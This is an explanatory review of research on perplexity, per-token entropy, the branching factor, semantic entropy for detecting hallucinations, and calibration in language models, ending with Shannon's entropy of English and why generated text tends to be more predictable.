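In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found almost no relation between a model's perplexity on long documents and its ability to use a long context, though many developers have cited low perplexity as evidence of that ability. The researchers argue that most tokens in a long document can be predicted from the few sentences before them, so the small number that depend on text thousands of tokens back have little effect on the average.

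In the LongEval test, a model has to retrieve a number from a long list. Most of the expected answer is a stock phrase that repeats the question, and only the number requires the list. For two models tested at a range of input lengths, perplexity on the tokens of the number closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to accuracy.

Ordinary documents don't come with the important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues devised a way to find them, which they call LongPPL:

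1. A capable model, the evaluator, scores each token twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only about the last 4,096 tokens.
2. A token counts as a key token if the whole text raises its log-probability by more than 2 nats, which makes it at least 7.4 times as likely. Its probability given the whole text must also be above e⁻², or about 0.14, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict in any case.
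3. LongPPL is the perplexity of the model being tested on the key tokens alone, given the whole text.

These two conditions distinguished the right tokens from the rest with 98.2 per cent accuracy on LongEval, where the right tokens are known. Fang and colleagues then computed both measures for a range of models on 50 long government reports and compared the results with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so the ideal correlation is −1.

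| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| All tokens, weighted by how much distant text helps | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| LongPPL (key tokens only) | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The middle option does strikingly poorly. Giving the key tokens extra weight is apparently not enough while the ordinary ones stay in the average. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), which uses the same method, reports that key tokens make up 1.42 per cent of the text. Suppose, with invented losses, that one model averages 1 nat on those tokens and 2 nats on everything else, while another averages 5 nats on the key tokens and 1.9 on the rest. The second model is far worse at using distant text, but its perplexity is lower, at 7.0 against 7.3. Its LongPPL is 148, against 2.7 for the first model.

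LongPPL has its own weaknesses. The evaluator has to be good at long texts, and when Fang and colleagues used each model to select its own key tokens, the measure no longer distinguished between the models. An evaluator with 8 billion parameters was good enough. A text can also have very few key tokens. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) repeated the procedure with another evaluator and found 3,920 key tokens in 49 reports and none in the fiftieth. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out any text with fewer than ten, because the results for such texts are occasionally extremely high.

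LongPPL is not a better measure than ordinary perplexity for general use. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested it on strategies for step-by-step reasoning, where the texts are short, and found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context available to three models made more than 40 per cent of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings. Distant text therefore seems to help many tokens slightly, perhaps by making the subject and style clearer, and a few tokens a lot. Ordinary perplexity reflects the small improvements, which may be why it keeps falling with longer contexts even in models that can't find a particular fact in the text.

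### Confident mistakes

Fang and colleagues considered whether the problem was the use of log probability as a measure or the choice of tokens to average, and blamed the choice of tokens. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) argue in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that both are at fault.

Their argument about averaging is a theorem about a model that reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to copy it exactly. The model must be a transformer of the usual kind, which predicts each token from those before it, and its way of encoding positions must meet a technical condition that most common ones satisfy. It always outputs the more probable bit and never gives either bit a probability of exactly zero. The most demanding assumption is that, for some endless string, the model correctly copies every beginning of it, however long, and gives each correct bit a probability that exceeds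 one half by at least a fixed margin.

The proof uses an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues. If two prompts of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of places, such a model gives almost the same probabilities after both. If we flip one bit in a stretch of N bits that the model copies well, and N is large, the model still outputs the original stretch and gets the flipped bit wrong. The wrong bit has a high but bounded surprisal, and the average divides it by N, so with enough bits the failed copy has almost the same perplexity as the correct one.

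For example, suppose a model gives a probability of 0.999 to every bit it outputs. A correct copy has a perplexity of 1.001. A 1,000-bit copy with one wrong bit has a perplexity of 1.008. If the copy is 100,000 bits long and has one wrong bit, its perplexity also rounds to 1.001.

Veličković and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained only to copy, and on Gemma 3 4B, a general open-weight model from Google. The original string was all zeros, and the altered one ended in a 1. As the strings got longer, the model's probabilities for the two strings converged. The probability of copying the zeros correctly mostly stayed high, while that of copying the altered string correctly collapsed, and the two perplexities moved closer together. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

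The theorem is less damaging to perplexity than it may sound. It proves that such strings exist but doesn't show how often they come up in practice. It also uses a strict standard, under which a copy with one wrong bit in 100,000 is a complete failure. Measuring accuracy as the share of correct bits would also miss the problem, because the score would be 99.999 per cent. Veličković and colleagues accept that this part of their work mostly supports Fang and colleagues, since it depends on the average.

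Their other argument applies even to a single yes-or-no answer. Suppose a model always has the same confidence c, meaning that it gives probability c to the answer it prefers and 1 − c to the other. If a share a of its answers is right, then:

log-perplexity = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

On questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a log-perplexity of 0.50, while one that is right 85 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a log-perplexity of 0.70. Anyone choosing the model with lower perplexity would pick the less accurate one. The 85 per cent model's log-perplexity is even slightly higher than that of a model that always gives each answer a probability of one half.

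| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 89.3% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Any | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Veličković and colleagues draw curves of equal perplexity, which show the accuracy a model needs at each level of confidence to match the perplexity of a given starting model. To match the model in the first row at a confidence of 0.99, a model has to be right 89.3 per cent of the time. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy does too, because a single mistake made with complete certainty has infinite surprisal. The required accuracy can also fall as confidence rises. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.6 has a log-perplexity of 0.55, while one that is right 77 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a log-perplexity of 0.54.

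Whether this makes perplexity skewed, as Veličković and colleagues say, depends on what the model is for. A model that is 99 per cent sure and wrong 15 per cent of the time gives bad probabilities, and the penalty is appropriate if something relies on those probabilities, as a speech recogniser does. If only the chosen answer matters, the penalty is misleading but easy to remove. A temperature of about 2.65 would lower the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.85 without changing any of its answers. The log-perplexity would then be 0.42, as in the last row, and the more accurate model would have the lower perplexity. However, finding the right temperature requires questions with known answers, and that temperature may not suit unfamiliar material.

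In practice, the problem showed up on unfamiliar material. Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, a task called parity. The training strings had up to 16 bits. They saved the model every 100 steps over 5,000 steps of training and tested each checkpoint on new strings. On strings of familiar lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity would have worked well. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, meaning that checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. Its average entropy was among the lowest, so it assigned unusually high probability to its answers, including the wrong ones.

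This result comes from one small model on an artificial task that transformers are known to do poorly on at new lengths, so it shows only that the reversal can happen. Fang and colleagues explain the long-document results better. They kept the logarithm and changed only which tokens went into the average, and the correlations went from near zero to −0.9 or stronger. If overconfidence were the main cause of those results, changing the tokens shouldn't have strengthened the correlations that much.

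### Post-trained models

Perplexity is a particularly bad way to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Post-training teaches a model to give good replies, and its perplexity on ordinary documents tends to rise as a result. *BehaviorBox* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B had a perplexity more than 4 points higher than the base model's. For a post-trained version of OLMo 7B, the increase was nearly 3 points.

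*BehaviorBox* also looked for kinds of words and contexts that one model predicts better than the other. It found 26 for the Llama pair. The chat model was better on 17 of them, including features of narrative style, while the base model was better on others, such as source attributions and archival formatting. Overall perplexity counts every token equally, so it gives little indication of whether a chat model predicts worse in places its users would care about.

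The *Perplexity* documentation for llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, notes that further training typically raises a model's perplexity even as people rate its output more highly. The project uses perplexity mainly on base models, to check for loss of quality.

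## What does entropy at each step say about a model's uncertainty?

Plotting entropy at each position in a text shows where the model had several likely ways to continue. At most positions it had only one. Entropy is near zero at the end of a long word, at the bracket that closes a formula and in the second half of a stock phrase, because the preceding tokens largely determine what comes next. It rises where several continuations are likely, such as at the start of a new sentence or at the name that answers a question.

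In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) plot the entropy at each step of one answer by Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Entropy spikes early, where the answer is narrowed to Britain, and again later, where the name Nicola is chosen. The tokens in between are almost determined by the text before them.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how unevenly entropy is spread across positions. They collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B as it reasoned step by step through problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, at a temperature of 1. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64 per cent of positions, which means that a single token had more than 99.8 per cent of the probability. Only 20 per cent of positions had an entropy above 0.672 nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the model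 was less uncertain than a coin toss at about four positions in five.

The tokens with the highest average entropy, which Wang and colleagues call forking tokens, were mostly words that link steps of the reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", or introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "define". The lowest-entropy tokens were word endings and fragments of code or formulas. To test whether forking tokens steer the reasoning, the researchers changed the temperature only at positions with entropy above 0.672 nats, and then only at the others. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at forking tokens improved the scores, while raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense.

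They also used the finding in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of wrong solutions less likely. Normally every token contributes to the update, but Wang and colleagues used only the fifth with the highest entropy. These are the percentages of AIME problems that the trained models solved, averaged over 16 attempts:

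| Base model | 2024, all tokens | 2024, top fifth | 2025, all tokens | 2025, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

Training on only the other four fifths of the tokens gave much worse results. This is partly expected, because if one token already has nearly all the probability, every sampled solution contains it and training has no alternative to compare it with. Leaving those tokens out helped the larger models, which is more surprising. The training problems were all mathematical, though, and nearly all the evidence comes from Qwen models. Wang and colleagues describe their one test on a Llama model as less convincing.

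The position with the highest entropy is not always the one that matters most. Yeom and colleagues aligned 500 one-sentence answers at the token where the actual answer begins and found that average entropy peaked there. But the highest entropy fell exactly on that token in only 20 per cent of individual answers, and within one token of it in only 32 per cent.

### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, summarise a model's freedom over a whole reply by averaging the entropy per step and taking the exponential. They call the result the branching factor:

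branching factor = exp(H(Y₁ … Yₙ | x) / n)

Here x is the prompt, Y₁ … Yₙ are the n output tokens, which vary between samples, and H is the entropy of the whole output in nats. By the chain rule, H is the sum of the expected entropies at each step, so H/n is the average per step.

The formula treats generation as a tree that splits into B branches at each of n steps, which gives Bⁿ end points. The exponential of the entropy H is the number of equally likely outputs that would be as uncertain as the model's, just as perplexity is the number of sides on a fair die that would be equally hard to predict. Setting Bⁿ equal to exp(H) and solving for B gives the branching factor. Speech recognition projects in the 1970s used "branching factor" for a count of options that ignored their probabilities. The version here is closer to perplexity, but it is measured on the model's own text, so it does not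 depend on how well the model predicts other people's writing.

Suppose four positions in five have zero entropy and the fifth is a choice among four equally likely tokens. The branching factor is then the fifth root of 4, or about 1.32. A value close to 1 still leaves room for variety because the options multiply from one position to the next. With a branching factor of 1.2, a 100-token output has effectively 1.2^100, or about 83 million, possible versions.

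To estimate the branching factor, Yang and colleagues drew 50 outputs for each prompt at a temperature of 1. At each step they kept only the smallest set of tokens that held 90 per cent of the probability, and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1. This removes unlikely tokens, so the estimate is lower than the full distribution would give. For example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04, only the first two tokens remain, and the effective number of options falls from 2.6 to 1.9.

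Yang and colleagues computed the entropy at every step for short outputs. For long ones they used the average surprisal of the sampled tokens, which requires only one probability per position. In long samples, mean surprisal approaches entropy, as it did for the toy model. Shannon's proof of this assumes that the source's statistics stay the same, which isn't true of a language model. Yang and colleagues therefore rely on a later result by Mudireddy and colleagues that doesn't need this assumption. When they checked it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap between the two measures vanished as outputs grew longer. Using mean surprisal in place of entropy works only if the surprisals come from the same truncated distribution that generated the text.

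They measured the branching factor of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on exam questions, news writing, stories, writing with forbidden words and prompts of random characters. Post-training typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5, and at the start of some outputs it fell from about 12 to 1.2. Post-training had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

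The reduction from post-training depends on the task and the settings. On science questions with worked examples in the prompt and a temperature of 0.6, the base version of Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31, and the post-trained version had 1.28. Post-training has less room to lower the branching factor when the prompt has already fixed the form of the answer and the temperature is low.

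Sampling settings should matter less when a model has fewer plausible next tokens. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removing truncation lowered the base 70B model's accuracy on the science questions from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent, but the post-trained model's only from 78.5 to 75.9. The accuracy of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still fell from 63.0 to 50.5 per cent, so post-training does not always make a model less sensitive to these settings.

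#### Why it falls during a reply

In most cases the branching factor also fell over the course of a reply, in both base and post-trained models. It fell even after prompts of random characters, which have no subject that could become clearer. Yang and colleagues replaced the first part of a model's own output with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped at that point, then fell again as the model added its own text. They conclude that the decline comes mainly from the model reading its own output, while post-training sets the overall level and makes the early decline steeper. Unexpected information mid-task, such as a message that part of a plan had failed, also raised the branching factor, though less in heavily post-trained models.

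#### Which stage of training lowers it

The stage of post-training that reduces the branching factor most varies between models. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on story writing in OLMo-2, whose developers, unlike most, published versions from between the stages. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on example responses (supervised fine-tuning) reduced it by 42.3 per cent, and training on pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimisation) reduced it by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9 and 25.6 per cent respectively. In a separate set of models from another project, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 with example responses and then only to 2.17 with either of two preference methods.

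A short prefix can have a similar effect without any training. Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama-3-70B write replies, with a small post-trained model supplying one word whenever the base model's most likely token had a low probability. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the branching factor dropped afterwards. This supports their view that post-training largely steers a model towards standard openings such as "Sure", after which the base model already had a narrow range of continuations.

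Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can raise a model's entropy at some positions. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, entropy tended to increase most where it was already high, and 86.67 per cent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were also in the base model's top fifth. Their method included a setting that encourages exploration, so other training methods may have different effects.

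### Wording and fact

Per-step entropy combines uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Post-training can reduce uncertainty about the wording without reducing uncertainty about the facts, so a model that has few likely continuations is not necessarily more likely to be right.

Yeom and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. The model gave a total probability of 0.501 to tokens that begin one of these names, mainly "Saint" at 0.244, "C" at 0.131 and "St" at 0.115. The most likely token was "Mos", at 0.312, which begins a wrong answer. A program that always takes the most likely token would choose "Mos", although the correct answer had more total probability.

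Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty by measuring entropy over meanings:

1. The model answers the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers at a temperature of 1.
2. Another language model compares the answers and groups those that imply each other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go together if the question was about the capital of France.
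3. The probability of each group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, rescaled so that the groups add up to 1. The entropy of these group probabilities is the semantic entropy.

If the answers' probabilities are unavailable, a simpler version uses the share of answers in each group. For five sampled answers about the capital of France, all worded differently, it gives these values in bits:

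| Sampled answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five ways of saying Paris | 2.32 | 0 |
| Three ways of saying Paris, two of saying Lyon | 2.32 | 0.97 |
| Five different cities | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Five ways of saying Lyon | 2.32 | 0 |

Counting every wording as a separate answer gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, in all four cases. Semantic entropy is correctly zero for the five paraphrases of Paris, because the model's only uncertainty was about phrasing. It is also zero if all five answers wrongly name Lyon.

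Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random numbers used in sampling. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The researchers state that the method does not address errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

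They tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions. The usual measure is AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while ordinary entropy over wordings averaged 0.691. For longer texts, they split a biography into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and calculated the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions.

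The method depends on grouping the answers correctly. In one of their own examples, two answers gave 1 October 1998 as the launch date of a television service and another gave only 1998. The method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common comparison tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Tools that check whether one sentence implies another gave correct answers that differed in length an average similarity of only 0.29. Tools that represent each sentence as a list of numbers made the opposite mistake, giving 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. A comparison model trained to recognise when two answers state the same fact raised the average AUROC to 0.76, from 0.68 for the best existing method.

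### When every sample agrees

Better grouping cannot help when all the samples really do give the same wrong answer. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at questions on which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Their results imply that between 14 and 44 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the model and the questions. Their alternative, which uses the model's raw scores from before softmax, reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 on the unanimous answers, which is better than guessing but still weak.

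In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on seven sets of questions and found that all samples fell into one group for 39 to 99 per cent of false answers, depending on the set. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62, close to guessing on several sets. A score based on token probabilities did better on all seven, at 0.56 to 0.81, even though the interface returned only one candidate token at each position.

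The 99 per cent figure probably overstates how often the answers agreed, because Pawar and colleagues grouped them using the kind of sentence comparison that Hoche and colleagues found to miss contradictions. The figure came from questions about financial texts with easily confused names, where a small difference in wording can change the fact being stated. On those questions, a measure that used the same similarities without grouping the answers reached an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.49 for semantic entropy. The grouping apparently discarded differences between the sampled answers.

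Models still often give the same wrong answer across samples when many people make the same mistake. TruthfulQA contains questions about popular misconceptions, which models can learn from their training text. On these questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an average semantic entropy of 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. The difference is in the expected direction but small compared with the spread, and the AUROC was 0.58.

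### How well entropy identifies false answers

Token entropy has the advantage of needing only one answer. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, tested ten models on eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each combination. The distribution of token entropies differed significantly between false and correct answers in 72 of the 80 combinations. But the means typically differed by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the token entropies of any one answer are weak evidence of whether it is true.

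For GPT-4o-mini, perplexity identified false answers better than semantic entropy on all eight sets, even though semantic entropy requires several answers to each question. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each measure did better on some of the sets. The advantage Farquhar and colleagues found for semantic entropy evidently doesn't hold for every model. Villani and colleagues also note that if a model gives high probability to a false answer, the answer's entropies can look the same as those of a true answer.

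| Source and models | Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, six open models | Semantic entropy | 0.79 (average) |
| The same | Entropy over wordings | 0.69 (average) |
| Ma and colleagues, two open models | Semantic entropy | 0.70–0.77 |
| Villani and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Semantic entropy | 0.53–0.65 |
| The same | Perplexity | 0.60–0.75 |
| Pawar and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Semantic entropy | 0.48–0.62 |
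| The same | Token probabilities | 0.56–0.81 |

These figures come from different questions and different ways of grouping and marking answers, so they don't prove that newer models make semantic entropy less useful.

*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between token entropy and the rate of false answers in 2,000 replies from a system that retrieves documents before answering. The sources supported 94 per cent of replies in the low-entropy range, while 72 per cent of those in the high-entropy range were false. In a sample of 100 high-entropy failures, 67 arose because the top retrieved passage was on the right subject but contradicted the facts. Entropy may work well in this system because bad retrieval is a common cause of errors and also makes the model less certain. The correlation may be weaker in systems whose errors have other causes.

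High entropy can also have harmless causes. *CrossHallu* (2026) found that for most models, the entropies of true and false answers overlapped heavily on an Arabic version of TruthfulQA. It suggests that some of the uncertainty came from the variety of Arabic word forms. Entropy separated true from false answers better on another set of questions, some of which were deliberately misleading.

### Confident errors and calibration

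A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 should be correct. Low entropy is a good reason to trust an answer only if the model is calibrated. If a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits. A calibrated model would be wrong in about one of every hundred such cases, but the overconfident model in the previous section was wrong in fifteen.

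Yeom and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that base models are well calibrated under suitable conditions and that post-training makes their calibration considerably worse. The training objectives help explain this. A base model is trained to minimise cross-entropy, which is lowest when its probabilities match the true frequencies in the text. Training for reward favours whichever response scores highest. If one answer scores slightly higher than another, the model maximises its expected reward by giving that answer all the probability, unless the training method includes something to prevent this.

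In their own experiments, post-training made models more confident in some wrong answers too. They examined cases where the tokens that could begin the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2, but the model chose a different first token. In post-trained Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest. In post-trained Llama models, it rose from 0.33 to 0.49. In the base models, it stayed near 0.30 at every size.

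Yeom and colleagues also report that in between 16 and 47 per cent of wrong answers by post-trained models, the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2, and that this share rose with model size. This is limited evidence that the models had the right answer available, because the measure covers only the first token. If the answer is Adam Smith, all the probability on "Adam" counts as support for it, even if the model then writes "Adam Levine". In about 80 per cent of the wrong answers that met the 0.2 threshold, the first token matched the correct answer and the reply went wrong later. Those where it didn't match made up only 3 to 10 per cent of all wrong answers.

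Models can also express uncertainty in words, which complicates the tests. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that "I don't know" should not count as a hallucination, because it warns the reader. They asked two open models each question in up to 30 wordings and with various sampling settings, to find errors that persisted without any admission of doubt. They call these errors confabulations, which is almost the reverse of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

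When the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", persistent errors fell from 36 to 4 per cent of the questions the models had answered wrongly. Seven uncertainty-based detection methods missed an average of 50.4 per cent of the remaining persistent errors, though results varied widely between methods. The methods gave their highest scores to questions on which the models sometimes admitted uncertainty. A detector can therefore do well on a test that counts "I don't know" as an error, yet miss many of the confident mistakes that readers most need to know about.

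A model can also be overconfident about an outcome that should be random. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model to flip a fair coin and reply only with the result. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, but GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of 0.999, with an entropy of 0.0083 bits, and DeepSeek's model gave it 0.998, with 0.02 bits. Both answered "heads" in all ten trials, half of which left out the word "fair". Both could still explain the probabilities correctly when asked.

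A language model can explain that a coin is fair by giving nearly all its probability to wording such as "each side has a probability of one half", but to act as a fair coin it has to divide its next-token probability equally between "heads" and "tails". "Heads" is an acceptable reply every time, so training that scores each reply separately doesn't push the model to produce "tails" half the time. Toney-Wails and Wails attribute the imbalance to patterns in the training data. When asked to roll a fair six-sided die, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's model both always answered 4, but GPT-4.1 gave that answer a probability of 0.924 and DeepSeek's model gave it 0.593.

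## How predictable is human writing, and is machine writing more so?

In 1951 no machine could predict English well, so Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, devised a guessing game to estimate the language's entropy from a person's predictions. It works because anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics, even if they can't put that knowledge into words.

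### Shannon's guessing game

In this guessing game, a reader sees the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and guesses the next character until they get it right, then moves on to the one after. The text uses only 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, with no capitals or punctuation. In one passage of 102 symbols, the reader got 79 right on the first guess and 8 on the second. Only 8 took more than five guesses. In a simpler version of the game, most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

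To convert guesses into bits, Shannon imagined that the reader had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could reconstruct the passage from just the number of guesses each letter took, by making that many guesses and keeping the last one. The list of numbers therefore holds the same information as the passage, but it is much easier to compress because most of the numbers are 1.

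If q₁ is the share of letters that the reader gets at the first guess, q₂ the share at the second guess, and so on, the entropy per letter lies between two bounds:

lower bound = Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i

upper bound = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The toy language with the tokens A, B, C and D shows why guess counts give only a range for the entropy. Someone who always guesses in alphabetical order needs one guess half the time, two guesses a quarter of the time, and three or four guesses an eighth of the time each. The upper bound is 1.75 bits, which is the toy language's actual entropy. But a different language could produce the same guess counts. Suppose the next token is certain at a quarter of positions, an even choice between two tokens at another quarter, and an even choice among all four at the remaining half. The average entropy is then 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 bits. Shannon proved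 that this is the lower bound for these guess counts, provided that the guesser always tries the most probable option first.

Shannon estimated the entropy of English using passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. Based on letter frequencies alone, the entropy was between 3.19 and 4.03 bits per letter. When the reader knew the previous 14 letters, the bounds fell to 1.2 and 2.1 bits, and with 100 letters they fell to 0.6 and 1.3. Shannon summarized this as about one bit per letter for ordinary literary English. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the entropy would be 4.76 bits.

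Shannon's estimate is rough. The bounds for 14 and for 100 known letters each came from only about a hundred guessed letters. The upper bound rises from 1.7 bits with 13 known letters to 2.1 bits with 14, although more context can't really make English less predictable. The proof of the lower bound also assumes ideal guessers, which people are not, but Shannon thought the bound was loose enough in other ways to more than make up for this. People generally guessed newspapers, scientific writing and poetry somewhat less well than literary prose.

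Still, later estimates are broadly consistent with the figure. In 1992, Brown and colleagues found an upper bound of 1.75 bits per character, which also covered capitals and punctuation. The modern estimate from Reddit stories is between 0.92 and 1.23 bits per character.

### Language models play the game

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) repeated the experiment with four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so they used the surprisal of each actual token instead of counting guesses. They converted the averages to per-character values because the models split text differently. As with any scoring model, the result is an upper bound on the entropy of the text.

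With 100 characters of context, surprisal on web pages was within Shannon's bounds. It kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest tested, with no sign of levelling off. Three of the models gave almost identical values beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests that the decline is a property of the text rather than of one model. Scheibner and colleagues read Shannon as finding a plateau at around 100 letters, though he allowed that paragraphs and chapters might lower the entropy further.

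This may not fully apply to writing in general. The web sample included only pages of at least 4,096 tokens, and very long pages may be more repetitive than most. The models may also have seen some of the pages in training. The researchers also included dated BBC articles because these allow a model to be tested on text newer than its training data.

One simple explanation for the decline is that a longer context makes the subject and style clearer. Scheibner and colleagues point out that if this were the whole explanation, the entropy left once the subject was fully known would have to be very small, less than half a bit per character. They also found, without using a model, that characters thousands of positions apart in web text are still slightly correlated.

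As the context grows, a larger share of tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable, which accounts for roughly half of the fall in average entropy. The other half comes from a small general drop in entropy among the remaining tokens. Spelling and grammar don't seem to explain the near-certain tokens, because a short context would be enough to predict tokens that depend only on spelling or grammar.

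Poetry was much less predictable than web pages or Wikipedia, and its surprisal did appear to reach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is the poems themselves or how little the models' training data resembled them. Zhong and colleagues found the same ranking with other models and texts: children's stories were the most predictable, then fiction, then modern poetry.

Zhong and colleagues also propose a reason for the ranking. They had a language model split each text into a few meaningful chunks, then split those chunks again, and so on down to single tokens. They compared the chunk sizes with those produced by randomly splitting a text into at most K parts at a time. The best match was K = 3 for children's stories by human authors, 4 for fiction and 6 for poetry. For K = 4, the entropy of the random splitting is about 2.5 nats per token, very close to the 2.56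 nats of surprisal they measured in the fiction. They take this as a sign that the way a text is organised into parts accounts for much of its entropy. But the calculation counts ways of dividing up a text and ignores its words, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Why generated text tends to be more predictable

A perfect model of human writing would produce text with the same statistics as human writing, so the two would be equally predictable on average by any measure based on probabilities. Some models come fairly close to this on ordinary web text. In three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested, average entropy at long contexts closely matched the average surprisal of the human text. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, had consistently lower entropy than surprisal, which means its predictions were overconfident.

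When machine text is more predictable than human text, the usual reason is that programs often don't sample from the model's probabilities unchanged. Many use a temperature below 1, and many remove unlikely tokens, commonly through top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. These methods all lower the surprisal of the text.

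The next table gives the mean surprisal of long toy texts, all scored with the toy model's original probabilities. The human writer uses all four tokens equally often.

| How the text comes about | Bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token | 1 | 2 |
| Nucleus sampling at 75 per cent (A and B only) | 1.33 | 2.52 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.36 | 2.57 |
| Temperature 1 | 1.75 | 3.36 |
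| Temperature 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Human writer | 2.25 | 4.76 |

Here the human text is less predictable than the model's output even at a temperature of 1, because the toy model is a poor match for this writer. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gap from 0.5 to 0.89 bits.

Post-training has a similar effect before anyone touches the temperature, because it usually lowers the model's branching factor.

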